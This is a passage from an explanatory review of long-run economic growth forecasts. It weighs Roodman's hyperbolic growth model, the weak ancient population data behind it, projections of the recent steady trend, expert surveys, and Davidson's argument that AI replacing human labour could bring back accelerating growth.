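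The interval contains 0, which is consistent with exponential growth but doesn't establish it. The interval also contains 0.4 and ends just short of Roodman's 0.55 for GWP. Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1. He explained that he had tested B > 0 against population estimates but mostly B = 1 against archaeological evidence, which made the essay confusing in places. Roodman also objected that the essay stated no error model. Garfinkel replied that, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible treatment of random shocks, an exponent significantly below 0.5 would count against the single-process view. By that standard, an interval ending at about 0.5 is borderline.

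Christiano attacked the exponential alternative with a short calculation. If growth was constant throughout the farming era, the rate after AD 0 should also describe the ten thousand years before. With fivefold growth between AD 0 and 1700, the earlier growth would be

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

Output in 1 CE was $78 billion in Roodman's series, so output in 10,000 BCE would have been about $6 million. That would support 15,000 people at subsistence, but the usual estimate of world population then is 4 million.

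Christiano himself showed that the calculation is very sensitive to the figure for AD 0. If that figure is too low and the economy only doubled between AD 0 and 1500, the same method gives 100-fold growth before AD 0, compared with 49-fold in Roodman's series, which makes a constant rate far more plausible. Garfinkel added that one unusually fast millennium could be due to chance, so he preferred a regression. Christiano preferred to compare growth over long, widely spaced periods because year-by-year rates are noisy.

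Garfinkel also drew on newer archaeological evidence. Researchers estimate how many people lived in each period by counting dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones. Most of the graphs he examined show a region's population surging within a few thousand years, often followed by a plateau or a decline. During these surges, population grew about as fast as in the standard estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. The pattern looks more like separate jumps than a steady climb, and the archaeologists often attribute the surges to the start of intensive agriculture. But Christiano suspects that the archaeologists may be using the surge itself to date intensive agriculture. He also doubts that remains reliably indicate population when people were changing how they lived. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that this evidence can't help decide between the two views.

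### Does simplicity favour a single curve?

Because the data are so weak, the answer depends heavily on which model a forecaster finds more plausible beforehand. Christiano prefers the single curve partly because it has fewer parameters. He also argues that three separate eras appeal to people mainly because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sharp breaks. He thinks this sense comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Another participant in the discussion found the parameter count only mildly persuasive, arguing that evidence about how similar systems grow should easily outweigh it.

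Garfinkel replies that simplicity is a poor guide when growth has recently sped up. A hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits such a case acceptably, but he suspects that extending it rarely gives good forecasts, because the speed-up is more often a one-off change of phase. He offers no count of cases to support this.

His historical reasons are stronger. The industrial revolution began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had something like thirty times as many people. South Korea's growth rate may have been around ten times North Korea's for much of their history, so bad institutions can hold growth back for decades whatever the size of the population. Before industry, almost all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which loosely limited production. Removing barriers like these could make growth surge without a long acceleration beforehand.

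Christiano treats much of this as noise, because over ten thousand years it makes little difference whether Britain or China industrialised first, or whether the other followed two centuries later or five. He also argues that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, unless they all changed together. Garfinkel thinks they did, and that some were linked. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal together then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

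Measured growth can also jump even when invention speeds up gradually. Anton Howes, an economic historian, noted in the discussion that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would have had little effect on total output, because most of the economy was farming. The same improvement would have had a far larger effect once manufacturing was a large sector.

Roodman accepts part of the regime view. He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because his own equation can't explain the industrial revolution as ordinary chance. He also gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. But he has seen no compact theory that produces them. Taken literally, Hanson's sum implies that the growth process behind modern industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, on a scale too small to notice.

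Jones's *Growth Over the Very Long Run* (1999) combines the two views. In its model, ideas drive growth throughout, yet thousands of years pass with almost no sustained growth in living standards before rapid growth begins. But to match the population record exactly, Jones had to add two outside shocks, the first of which was an improvement in property rights.

### Where the ancient figures come from

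Kremer, Roodman and Hanson (through DeLong) use largely the same population figures for the farming era, which come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a book.

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, notes that McEvedy and Jones gave population totals for Germany before the late Middle Ages even though they wrote that there were almost no data. In many cases they apparently chose a round growth rate first and derived the population from it. They gave 35% of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000, and set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's for every date before 1900. Rounding adds further error. Their figures for Portugal rise 39%, from 900,000 people in 1400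 to 1.25 million in 1500, but the unrounded rise could be from 19% to 58%.

The worst problem for curve fitting is circular reasoning. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. A smooth curve will fit figures that were chosen because they lie on one. The same problem weakens Garfinkel's regression. According to Guinnane, McEvedy and Jones believed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages, so an exponent near zero may partly reflect their belief.

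Other series provide little independent confirmation. Roodman reports that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Guinnane mainly criticizes research on individual countries. Separate mistakes about different countries can partly cancel out in a world total, but mistakes that come from a shared assumption do not.

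Hanson's series has only two figures from before 10,000 BCE, and they are even less reliable. The first, ten thousand people at about two million BCE, comes from genetic evidence. Roodman objects that such evidence shows only the size of the breeding population from which people today descend. The second, half a million people, appears to result from an arithmetic error, since the inhabited area and population density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson's estimate of how fast foraging economies grew depends on these figures, and one of the ratios behind his forecast depends on that estimate.

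For income, Roodman uses Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person for the years 1, 1000, and 1500 onwards. He fills the earlier gaps by assuming that income moved in step with population, which probably gives the wrong result for the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. DeLong instead inferred early incomes from the rate of population growth. His estimates rise from $404 to $494 over the first millennium, while Maddison's fall from $467 to $453. These disagreements affect total output less than the errors in population do, because income per person changed so little before 1500.

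### Evidence from English wages

Wages offer a way to study early growth without using the atlas. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their starting point, as in Kremer's model, is that land is fixed, so wages fall as population rises unless productivity improves. In its simplest form, with A for productivity and α for the sensitivity of wages to population, the relation is

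log(wage) = constant + log(A) − α·log(population)

The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because it cut the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a value of 0.70. Once α is known, any change in wages that population doesn't explain must come from productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. In the fuller version of the model, productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Much of the extra growth in output during the industrial revolution came from the falling importance of land in production, which supports Garfinkel's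 point about material limits.

The result looks like a change of regime, although the change began about two centuries before the traditional date of the industrial revolution. But it doesn't rule out the slow growth in Kremer's data, where world population grew by 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500. In the wage model, that corresponds to productivity growth of 0.4% per decade, which is within the range of −1% to 2% that Bouscasse and colleagues give for the period before 1600 in the simple version of the model. They also allowed average growth to change at only two points, and fixed one of them at 1810, so their method would turn a gradual acceleration into steps. And data from one country are a limited test of Kremer's mechanism, which concerns everyone who shares ideas.

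### How much the errors matter

Roodman tested how far errors in the old figures could affect his forecast. His error margins are based on a climate database that gives no probability that the true values lie within them. He first lowered every figure according to its margin, which cut output in 10,000 BCE to 37% of its original value, and refitted the equation. B fell from 0.55 to 0.49, and the median explosion date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising every figure in the same way, which multiplied the earliest by 2.7, gave a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043.

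Switching from Roodman's series to DeLong's changed the date more. With both series ending in 2000, B fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and the median explosion date moved from 2031 to 2022.

Raising or lowering all the old figures together ignores the more damaging possibility that one of them is wrong relative to its neighbours. In Roodman's series, output grew by an average of 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and by 0.08% a year between 1 and 1500, so growth seems to have doubled within the farming era. But if we raise only the figure for 1 CE by 75%, which is within its stated margin, growth is roughly 0.045% a year in both periods and the acceleration disappears.

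Roodman's exponent for the whole record would probably remain positive after such a correction, because the modern rise in growth is so large. For the same reason, the exponent is weak evidence of whether growth was already accelerating before the modern rise. A forecaster who treats the industrial revolution as one stage of a much older trend needs evidence from before it, and the estimates for that period are too poor to provide any.

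Other conclusions hold even if the ancient figures are badly wrong. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply output about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, so modern growth rates can't have lasted long in any earlier era. Growth also clearly rose between 1500 and 1950, although Garfinkel warns against reading much into the exact shape of the rise. Population estimates for most of the world before 1800 are guesses, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Without reliable figures for the farming era, Christiano returns to his initial preference for continuous but noisy acceleration. Garfinkel still leans towards a phase transition, but considers the two views about equally plausible.

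## The case for projecting the steady growth of the last 150 years

Forecasters who extend the recent trend avoid most of the problems with ancient data because they use yearly estimates of national output instead of guesses about how many people lived in a region two thousand years ago. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses figures from 1900 to 2017 for 113 countries, which together produce 96% of world output. Even this record covers fewer countries in earlier years, and never more than 52 before 1950.

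The recent figures also come from the kind of economy being forecast. A forecaster who uses only data from after birth rates fell doesn't have to assume that the old link between output and population will return.

A projection of steady growth also starts from the actual current growth rate. Roodman's fitted curve starts at roughly twice that rate, and anyone forecasting from it has to explain the gap.

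Davidson defines the standard story to include both a marked slowdown in growth by 2100 and a rise to about 4% a year. In most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson reviewed, economists assume, as Solow did, that technology improves at a constant percentage rate. This assumption extends the past trend but adds no reason to expect it to continue, so the case for these projections depends on the historical record.

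### From a trend to a range of outcomes

Climate economists need to know how uncertain long-run growth is, because the damage from carbon dioxide emitted today depends on how rich people will be in a century or more. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, developed a method for putting ranges on US growth over the next 10 to 75 years. The later model covers many countries at once. It splits the logarithm of each country's output per person into two parts:

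log(output per person) = f + c

Here f is a path shared by all countries, which closely follows the average of the rich countries in the OECD, and c is the country's own distance from that path. The shared path grows each year by

growth of f = m + short-lived shocks

where m is the underlying growth rate. It can drift, but it tends to return to a long-run average, with about half of any gap closing in a century. Before estimating anything, Müller and colleagues filter out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions. For a country with all 118 years of data, this leaves 17 numbers. A century of annual figures therefore contains much less information about long-run growth than its length suggests.

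The median forecast for the shared path is growth of 1.9% a year over the next century. For the United States, the 67% range runs from 0.7% to 2.6%. Americans would be twice as rich in a hundred years at the bottom of that range and thirteen times as rich at the top. Under the model, there is a one-in-three chance that growth will fall outside the range.

The width of the range depends on how far m can drift, and the data contain almost no information about that. Müller and colleagues' estimate of the drift barely differed from what they had assumed before looking at the data. Halving the assumed drift narrowed the 67% range for the shared path from 0.9–2.7% to 1.3–2.6%, and raising it by half widened the range to 0.5–2.9%. Both a constant rate of 1.9% and a drifting rate are consistent with the whole period since 1900, so we can't tell from the record alone whether steady growth is a lasting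 feature of rich economies or just how one century turned out.

The model also relies on an assumption that countries are slowly drawn towards the shared path. When Müller and colleagues instead forecast each country from its own history, the median forecast was that South Korea would be more than six times as rich per person as the United States in a hundred years. South Korea's rapid growth is well measured, but few economists would extend it for a century. The model's more sensible forecast depends on a judgement about how catch-up growth ends.

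Müller and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1977 and forecast the following decades. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range relative to the shared path, so the forecasts were too optimistic. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did better. Other methods can understate the uncertainty badly. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, tested an existing method in simulations. When shocks faded very slowly and the forecast period was long compared with the data, the method's ranges contained the true outcome only about half as often as they should have.

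Forecasters sometimes also narrow the ranges by hand. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, used the projections of Müller and colleagues but censored the most extreme growth paths because they lay beyond any country's historical record. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove a statistical model's wilder results. But the remaining range is not evidence against explosive growth, because the censoring excluded growth without precedent.

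### What experts said about growth to 2100

Experts can consider things that a statistical model leaves out. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed economists and reported a median forecast of 2.1% a year for growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. That is much more uncertainty than climate researchers had assumed. If the distribution is bell-shaped, growth has about a two-in-three chance of averaging between 1.0% and 3.2% a year.

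The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), a set of slides with interim results from 11 experts, shows how the researchers reached such figures. They asked each expert for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth and fitted a bell curve to the answers. The experts' central estimates ranged from 0.6% to 4.3%. One expert was so confident that the fitted curve gave an 80% chance that growth would average between about 2.1% and 2.6% for the rest of the century.

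The researchers showed the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and, according to Davidson, started with a warm-up question about recent US growth. They did not show the experts the longer record of acceleration or mention anything that might cause explosive growth, such as advanced AI. They also did not ask about outcomes that an expert thought less than 10% likely, so any probability beyond the 90th percentile comes from the shape of the bell curve, which the researchers chose. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

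All the experts surveyed put at least a 90% chance on average growth staying below 5%. But an average over 90 years can hide a period of explosive growth. If output per person grew by 2% a year for eighty years and then by 30% a year for ten, the average would be 4.8%. Under a bell curve with the survey's median and standard deviation, an average that high has a little under a 1% chance. Davidson thinks the experts probably did consider explosive growth very unlikely, which is the natural reading. But they might have given it a higher probability if the researchers had asked about it directly.

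### Forecasts that take advanced AI into account

A newer survey deals with part of this problem. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of US growth from 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. They also asked what would happen under rapid AI progress, a scenario in which AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching people's current cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

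The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth over the five years before each date. The ranges run from the group's median 10th percentile to its median 90th percentile.

| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
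| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |

The economists' median for 2050 is higher than two official long-term projections, of 1.3% and 1.6%, but no group's forecast comes near 30%. Even assuming that machines can do most work better than people, the median economist expects growth slightly below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. So the earlier survey's failure to mention AI probably isn't the main reason its forecasts were so close to the trend.

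Some forecasts were far from the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave a 90th percentile of about 16% or more for growth in 2050, assuming rapid progress. One economist entered 20% growth as the best case and a fall of 100% as the 10th percentile, to represent a catastrophe. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10%, so the pooled figures can't show how much probability the respondents gave to 30% growth. They found that the economists disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it would arrive.

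The economists mainly argued that new technologies take decades to spread, that populations are ageing, and that power plants and data centres are slow to build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that some also pointed to the lack of precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Historical growth trends were the superforecasters' most common consideration. To the extent that their forecasts are based on the 150-year record, they are not independent support for projecting it forward.

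Also, only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers invited completed the survey. Just two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. Weighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts, but weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people who answered and people who didn't.

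### How steady the trend has been

A straight line through 150 years of data is an in-sample fit too, and on a chart that long it can make growth look steadier than it was. Müller and colleagues report average growth in output per person over periods of about 30 years.

| Period | United States | OECD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
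| 1961–1990 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 1991–2017 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 3.0% |

Income doubles in 50 years at 1.4% annual growth and in 28 years at 2.5%. A forecaster who projected the US growth rate of 1961–1990 forward would have overestimated growth in the next period by a full percentage point a year. The swings in other rich countries were larger. In the slides from the Modeling Uncertainty Project, growth in high-income countries rises from 1.6% a year in 1925–1950 to 3.4% in the next 25 years, then falls to 2.2%.

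Changes like these led the economist Lant Pritchett to describe national growth as episodic, and other economists went on to model it as a series of sudden breaks between growth regimes. The line through US history is an average of slower and faster periods, so its slope depends somewhat on where it starts and ends. But the averages in the table are all within 1.2% to 3.0%, while explosive growth would require about 30%. The record therefore gives much better grounds for doubting that growth will rise tenfold without some new cause than for forecasting 2.0% instead of 1.5%.

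People before the industrial revolution could have said the same. In Roodman's series, world output grew by an average of 0.31% a year between 1500 and 1820. If a forecaster in 1700 had somehow known that rate and extended it, the forecast would have held up well for more than a century. But growth at the same rate from 1820 would have brought world output to about $1.4 trillion in 2019, and it was actually $74 trillion. The forecaster would have been wrong to treat the slow growth as permanent, and better data would not have helped much, because the slow growth was real.

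### Counting in years or in doublings

If growth were likely to jump in any given decade, 150 years without a jump would be surprising, so this record is evidence against frequent jumps. Davidson accepts this but argues that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another rise. How strong this evidence is depends on how we measure history and on which alternative we compare with steady growth.

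Output per person at the economic frontier may have grown at a roughly steady rate since the 1870s, but the growth rate of world output kept rising until the middle of the twentieth century. The steady period for world output, from 1950 to 2019, makes up about 0.6% of the 12,000 years in Roodman's series. But it contains 3.8 of the roughly 15.5 doublings in world output since 10,000 BCE, almost a quarter.

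The recent past fits poorly with the view that growth rises smoothly with the size of the economy. Output multiplied fourteenfold between 1950 and 2019. With a scale exponent of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about fourfold, but it fell slightly. Roodman's equation makes growth depend on output rather than on time, so by its measure this is a long pause, even if seventy years seems brief.

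The steady growth of the last 150 years is much weaker evidence against occasional jumps in growth. The table gives a rough illustration, assuming that the start of farming and the industrial revolution were the only two jumps since 10,000 BCE and that jumps arrive at random at a constant average rate. It compares the results of measuring that rate per year and per doubling of output, with output growing by 2.5% a year until 2100 unless a jump occurs.

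| | Counted in years | Counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between jumps | 6,000 years | 7.7 doublings |
| Chance of no jump from 1950 to 2019 | 99% | 61% |
| Chance of a jump from 2019 to 2100 | 1.3% | 31% |

If we measure time in years, jumps in growth are so rare that 150 years of steady growth would be almost certain whether or not jumps are still possible. The steady growth is therefore almost no evidence that jumps are over, though their rarity still makes the standard forecast look safe. If we measure time in doublings of the economy, the steady growth is modest evidence that jumps are over. Someone who began with even odds would move to about 62% that they are over, and would then put the chance of another jump by 2100 at about 12%. Two past jumps are too few to give a reliable rate, and another jump might not be large enough to bring explosive growth. But if jumps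 are still possible, changing the unit alone raises the chance of one by 2100 from about 1% to 31%, a much larger change than any improvement in the fit of the recent trend could produce.

It would make sense to measure the time between jumps in growth in years if the jumps depended on something unrelated to the economy's size, such as a change in climate. Doublings of the economy make more sense as the unit if jumps come from people trying new things, since a large economy contains many more such attempts in a year than a small one. The second explanation seems more plausible for the industrial revolution, and it makes the standard forecast for 2100 less secure than its long record suggests.

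Over short periods the forecast remains strong even when we count in doublings. Ten years of growth at 2.5% is only about a third of a doubling, which puts the chance of a jump in the next decade at 4% to 5%. When Davidson considers only the two trends, he similarly relies more on the recent one for the near future and gives the longer record more weight as he forecasts further ahead.

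## The case that a fitted curve holds only while its causes do

Whether to count history in years or in doublings depends on what makes growth speed up, which a record of output can't show. Davidson therefore asks what caused each trend, and he trusts a fitted curve only while that cause still operates. His account of past growth draws on Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) and on similar work by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil. In this account, a feedback loop drove the long acceleration, and growth became steady after the loop broke in about 1880.

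### Inputs that grow with output

An input to production is accumulable if more output leads to more of that input. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in machines and buildings. In a poor farming society, people are accumulable too, since more food lets more children survive. Technology is also accumulable if a larger population has more ideas. Land is not accumulable, because nobody can reinvest a harvest to make more land.

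Growth tends to accelerate when the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns, meaning that doubling all of them more than doubles output. The simplest example has a single input, K. Let output be K^a, and suppose people reinvest a fixed share s of it. Then

growth rate of K = s·K^(a−1)

This is the power-law equation again, with a scale exponent B of a − 1. If a is 1.5, doubling K multiplies output by 2.8 and raises the growth rate by 41%. If a is 0.5, doubling K raises output by only 41% and lowers the growth rate by 29%.

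As in Kremer's model, the increasing returns come from ideas, which any number of people can use, while the fixed supply of land reduces returns. People, capital and ideas reinforced one another as long as the effect of new ideas outweighed the shortage of land.

### When higher incomes stopped meaning more children

In developed countries, birth rates have fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have risen. With this change, known as the demographic transition, extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Capital and technology could still reinforce each other, but Davidson calculates that this effect alone is too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research.

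Jones explains the transition by how people divide their time between work and raising children. Near subsistence, a higher wage lets them afford more of everything, including children. Well above subsistence, a further rise mainly increases the pay they lose for each hour spent on children, so births fall. Death rates fall throughout. Population growth therefore rises and then declines as income grows.

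| Income per person (1990 dollars) | Population growth Jones tried to match | Population growth in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | −0.05% |
| 948 | 0.82% | 1.05% |
| 2,792 | 2.02% | 1.79% |
| 4,533 | 1.81% | 1.81% |
| 20,000 | 0.70% | 0.77% |
| 50,000 | 0% | −0.04% |

The three middle rows are world averages for 1875–1900, the 1960s and the 1980s. The other three are Jones's rough guesses.

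The timing of the slowdown fits this explanation fairly well. If falling birth rates ended the acceleration, it should have ended first in the rich countries, where birth rates fell first. According to Davidson, models of unbroken acceleration start to overestimate frontier growth per person in about 1900, but growth of gross world product only in about 1960. World population growth was still rising well into the twentieth century, and in Jones's figures it is higher in the 1960s than in the 1980s.

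### Growth that needs ever more researchers

A broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed near 2%. Davidson is about 75% confident that the answer lies in semi-endogenous growth models, in which research drives technology but gets harder as technology advances. In a simple version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and d is a constant:

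yearly increase in A = d·L·A^φ

The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above 0, existing knowledge makes researchers more productive. If it is below 0, the easy discoveries are running out, and each researcher adds less than before. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = d·L/A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The bottom grows 1 − φ times as fast as A, so steady growth requires

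growth rate of A = (growth rate of L)/(1 − φ)

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from about 80 years of US data, so 1 − φ is 3.1. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3%. Once technology has doubled, sustaining the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as many researchers. This is why far more people can work in research today than a century ago without faster growth.

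The same equation implies that growth will slow as population growth does. If the number of researchers grows by only 1% a year, technology growth eventually drops to about 0.3%. If the number stops growing, the reciprocal of the growth rate rises by 3.1 every year, so growth of 1.3% would halve in 25 years and halve again in the next 50. Davidson cites a projection from a model of this type in which output per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100. His test therefore also counts against extending the recent trend. Without a major advance in AI, he expects growth to fall below 2%.

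Roodman objects that US growth stayed steady while population growth slowed. Davidson replies that other changes made up the difference. A larger share of people went into research, education improved, more countries reached the frontier, and employers opened skilled jobs to women and to people of colour. He cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that the rising share of people in research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither trend can continue indefinitely; the share of people in research, for example, can't exceed 100%. Davidson's reply is plausible, but it means that several separate changes happened to offset slower population growth for decades.

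### The knife-edge problem

Other theories produce steady growth from a constant number of researchers, but only by setting φ to exactly 1, so that A cancels out of the growth rate. If φ is slightly higher, technology becomes infinite on a definite date, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades towards zero. Economists call this requirement a knife-edge condition. It is hard to justify because φ reflects two unrelated effects, the help that researchers get from earlier discoveries and the loss of the easiest ones, and nobody has a good reason to expect these to combine to exactly 1. Solow remarked of a similar model that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

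Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models needs some condition of this kind, though not every such condition is implausible. In Galor and Weil's theory, for example, fast growth leads people to have fewer children, which slows growth, and slow growth has the opposite effect. Davidson accepts that this would keep growth stable but doubts it will happen, because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, spending on technology would make growth explode if new firms didn't keep dividing the money among more firms. Davidson finds this hard to believe, since it implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

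Semi-endogenous models also have a knife-edge condition, that the number of researchers must grow at a constant rate. But we can check this one against data. It was roughly true in the twentieth century, and population forecasts suggest that it won't be true in the twenty-first.

Davidson concludes that steady growth may be only a transition, either to slower growth or back to acceleration. The knife-edge problem supports this for the very long run, but it matters less for a forecast to 2100. If growth starts at 2%, the number of researchers is constant and φ is 1.1 instead of 1, technology becomes infinite only after 500 years, and growth after 75 years is still only about 2.4%. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to about 1.7% over the same 75 years. A forecast of roughly 2% growth this century therefore only requires φ to be close to 1. Bloom's estimate of −2.1 is a much bigger problem for that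 forecast because it is far from 1. Davidson still gives about a 25% chance that frontier growth per person will stay near 2% until 2100 even if population growth slows.

### Machines as a new supply of labour

More capital currently adds less and less to output unless the number of workers also grows. A company that keeps buying laptops eventually has nobody left to use them. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs as well as people do, the company could buy the labour along with the laptops. Before 1880, extra output increased the supply of labour because it led to more people. Since then it has led to richer people instead. In this scenario, extra output would again increase the supply of labour, by leading to more AI systems.

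In the extreme case, machines replace people in every task and output is simply Y = A·K. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = s·A − δ

In an ordinary economy, a single improvement in technology makes people richer but raises growth only temporarily. Here technology, A, is part of the growth rate, so the same improvement raises growth permanently, and continuing improvement makes growth accelerate.

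Suppose that each year, each unit of capital yields 0.32 units of output, people reinvest a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out. Capital then grows by 8% minus 5%, or 3% a year. If technology doubles, capital grows by 16% minus 5%, or 11% a year. Growth would stay at 11% even if technology never improved again.

Acceleration of this kind can still be slow. In this example, output grows by 30% a year only once technology reaches about 4.2 times its starting level, which takes about 110 years if technology improves by 1.3% a year. If machines also do the research, and research keeps getting harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, it takes roughly 60 years. But machines could improve much faster than technology as a whole. Davidson describes a model by Hanson in which the productivity of computers doubles every two years. In that model, fully replacing human labour with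 computers raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

These results all depend on how well machines can replace people, since a few essential tasks that only people can do might hold back everything else. They also leave out regulation, shortages of materials and other practical obstacles. But they don't depend on unusual economic assumptions. Davidson points out that even a conventional model, which assumes that technology improves at a constant rate without explaining why, predicts accelerating growth once capital can replace labour.

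### Why Davidson changed his mind about Roodman's curve

Davidson spent much of his early research on Roodman's model, and at first he thought it deserved more weight than standard forecasts, at least for the distant future. Roodman used far more data and tried to explain technological progress, while the standard models assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate.

He changed his mind when he saw that semi-endogenous models could justify that assumption. The number of researchers had grown roughly exponentially, so technology had too. The same models also explained the earlier acceleration if output fed back into population. The main difference was that Roodman's model kept this feedback after 1880, when it no longer existed in developed countries. Roodman's equation for gross world product has no explicit population term, and he derives it from a broader model in which every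 input grows with output. That model can produce acceleration even with a constant population, but Davidson found that this requires parameter values that are hard to reconcile with the past century of steady growth.

He now trusts semi-endogenous models by default, and would trust Roodman's extrapolation only if something made the labour supply depend on output again. Advanced AI is the most discussed possibility, but human cloning or a large change in how many children people choose to have could have the same effect. He also recalculated the curve from actual recent growth rates, which delays its predictions by decades.

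This change of mind also ruled out using the curve to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Some people had reasoned that it must be coming soon, because the curve predicts 30% growth by the 2040s and only AI could cause such growth. But if the curve applies only once AI has restored the feedback, a forecaster would have to estimate the arrival of AI from other evidence before using the growth model.

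In 2021 Davidson first put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time at more than 30%, then put the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives a chance of explosive growth by 2100 of more than 10%, though elsewhere in the same study he puts it at about 30%. He based the first estimate on his colleagues' reports and a survey of AI practitioners. On average, the practitioners gave either a 30% or a 60% chance of full automation by 2080, depending on how the researchers worded the question, and better data on ancient economies would not narrow that gap.

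### Models built with both periods in view

Davidson's theory matches the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth since. But Jones, Galor and Weil knew about both periods when they built their models, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction published in 1880 would have been. A simulation of Jones's model needs 19 parameters, and the ones that govern births come from fitting the six rows in the table above, three of which are guesses. The model's ability to reproduce falling birth rates is therefore not independent evidence for it. Davidson accepts that such models are complex, that economists designed them to explain long-run patterns, and that this is a reason not to trust them too much.

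The feedback loop also explains less of the acceleration than a summary of the theory suggests. In Jones's simulation, people in the twentieth century produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people in 25,000 BCE. He divides this increase into three factors that multiply together:

108 (larger population) × 4 (help from earlier ideas) × 245 (better rewards for inventors)

The largest factor comes from an improvement in property rights, which is outside the loop. Jones represents it as an increase in the share of output paid to inventors. Without the large improvement he infers for the twentieth century, the industrial revolution in his simulation comes more than 300 years later. The loop may be real, but on these figures it accounts for only about half of the rise, measured on a logarithmic scale.

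A very different model can match the same two periods. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's model, people can produce with either of two technologies, only one of which depends on land. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700 1870* (2009) explains that productivity rises by 3.2% per 35-year generation in the land-based technology and by 52% in the other, for reasons outside the model. At first only the land-based technology is worth using. The other improves unused until it becomes competitive, and an industrial revolution follows automatically. More people never lead to more ideas in this model. We therefore can't tell from the fit to history whether the population loop caused the acceleration.

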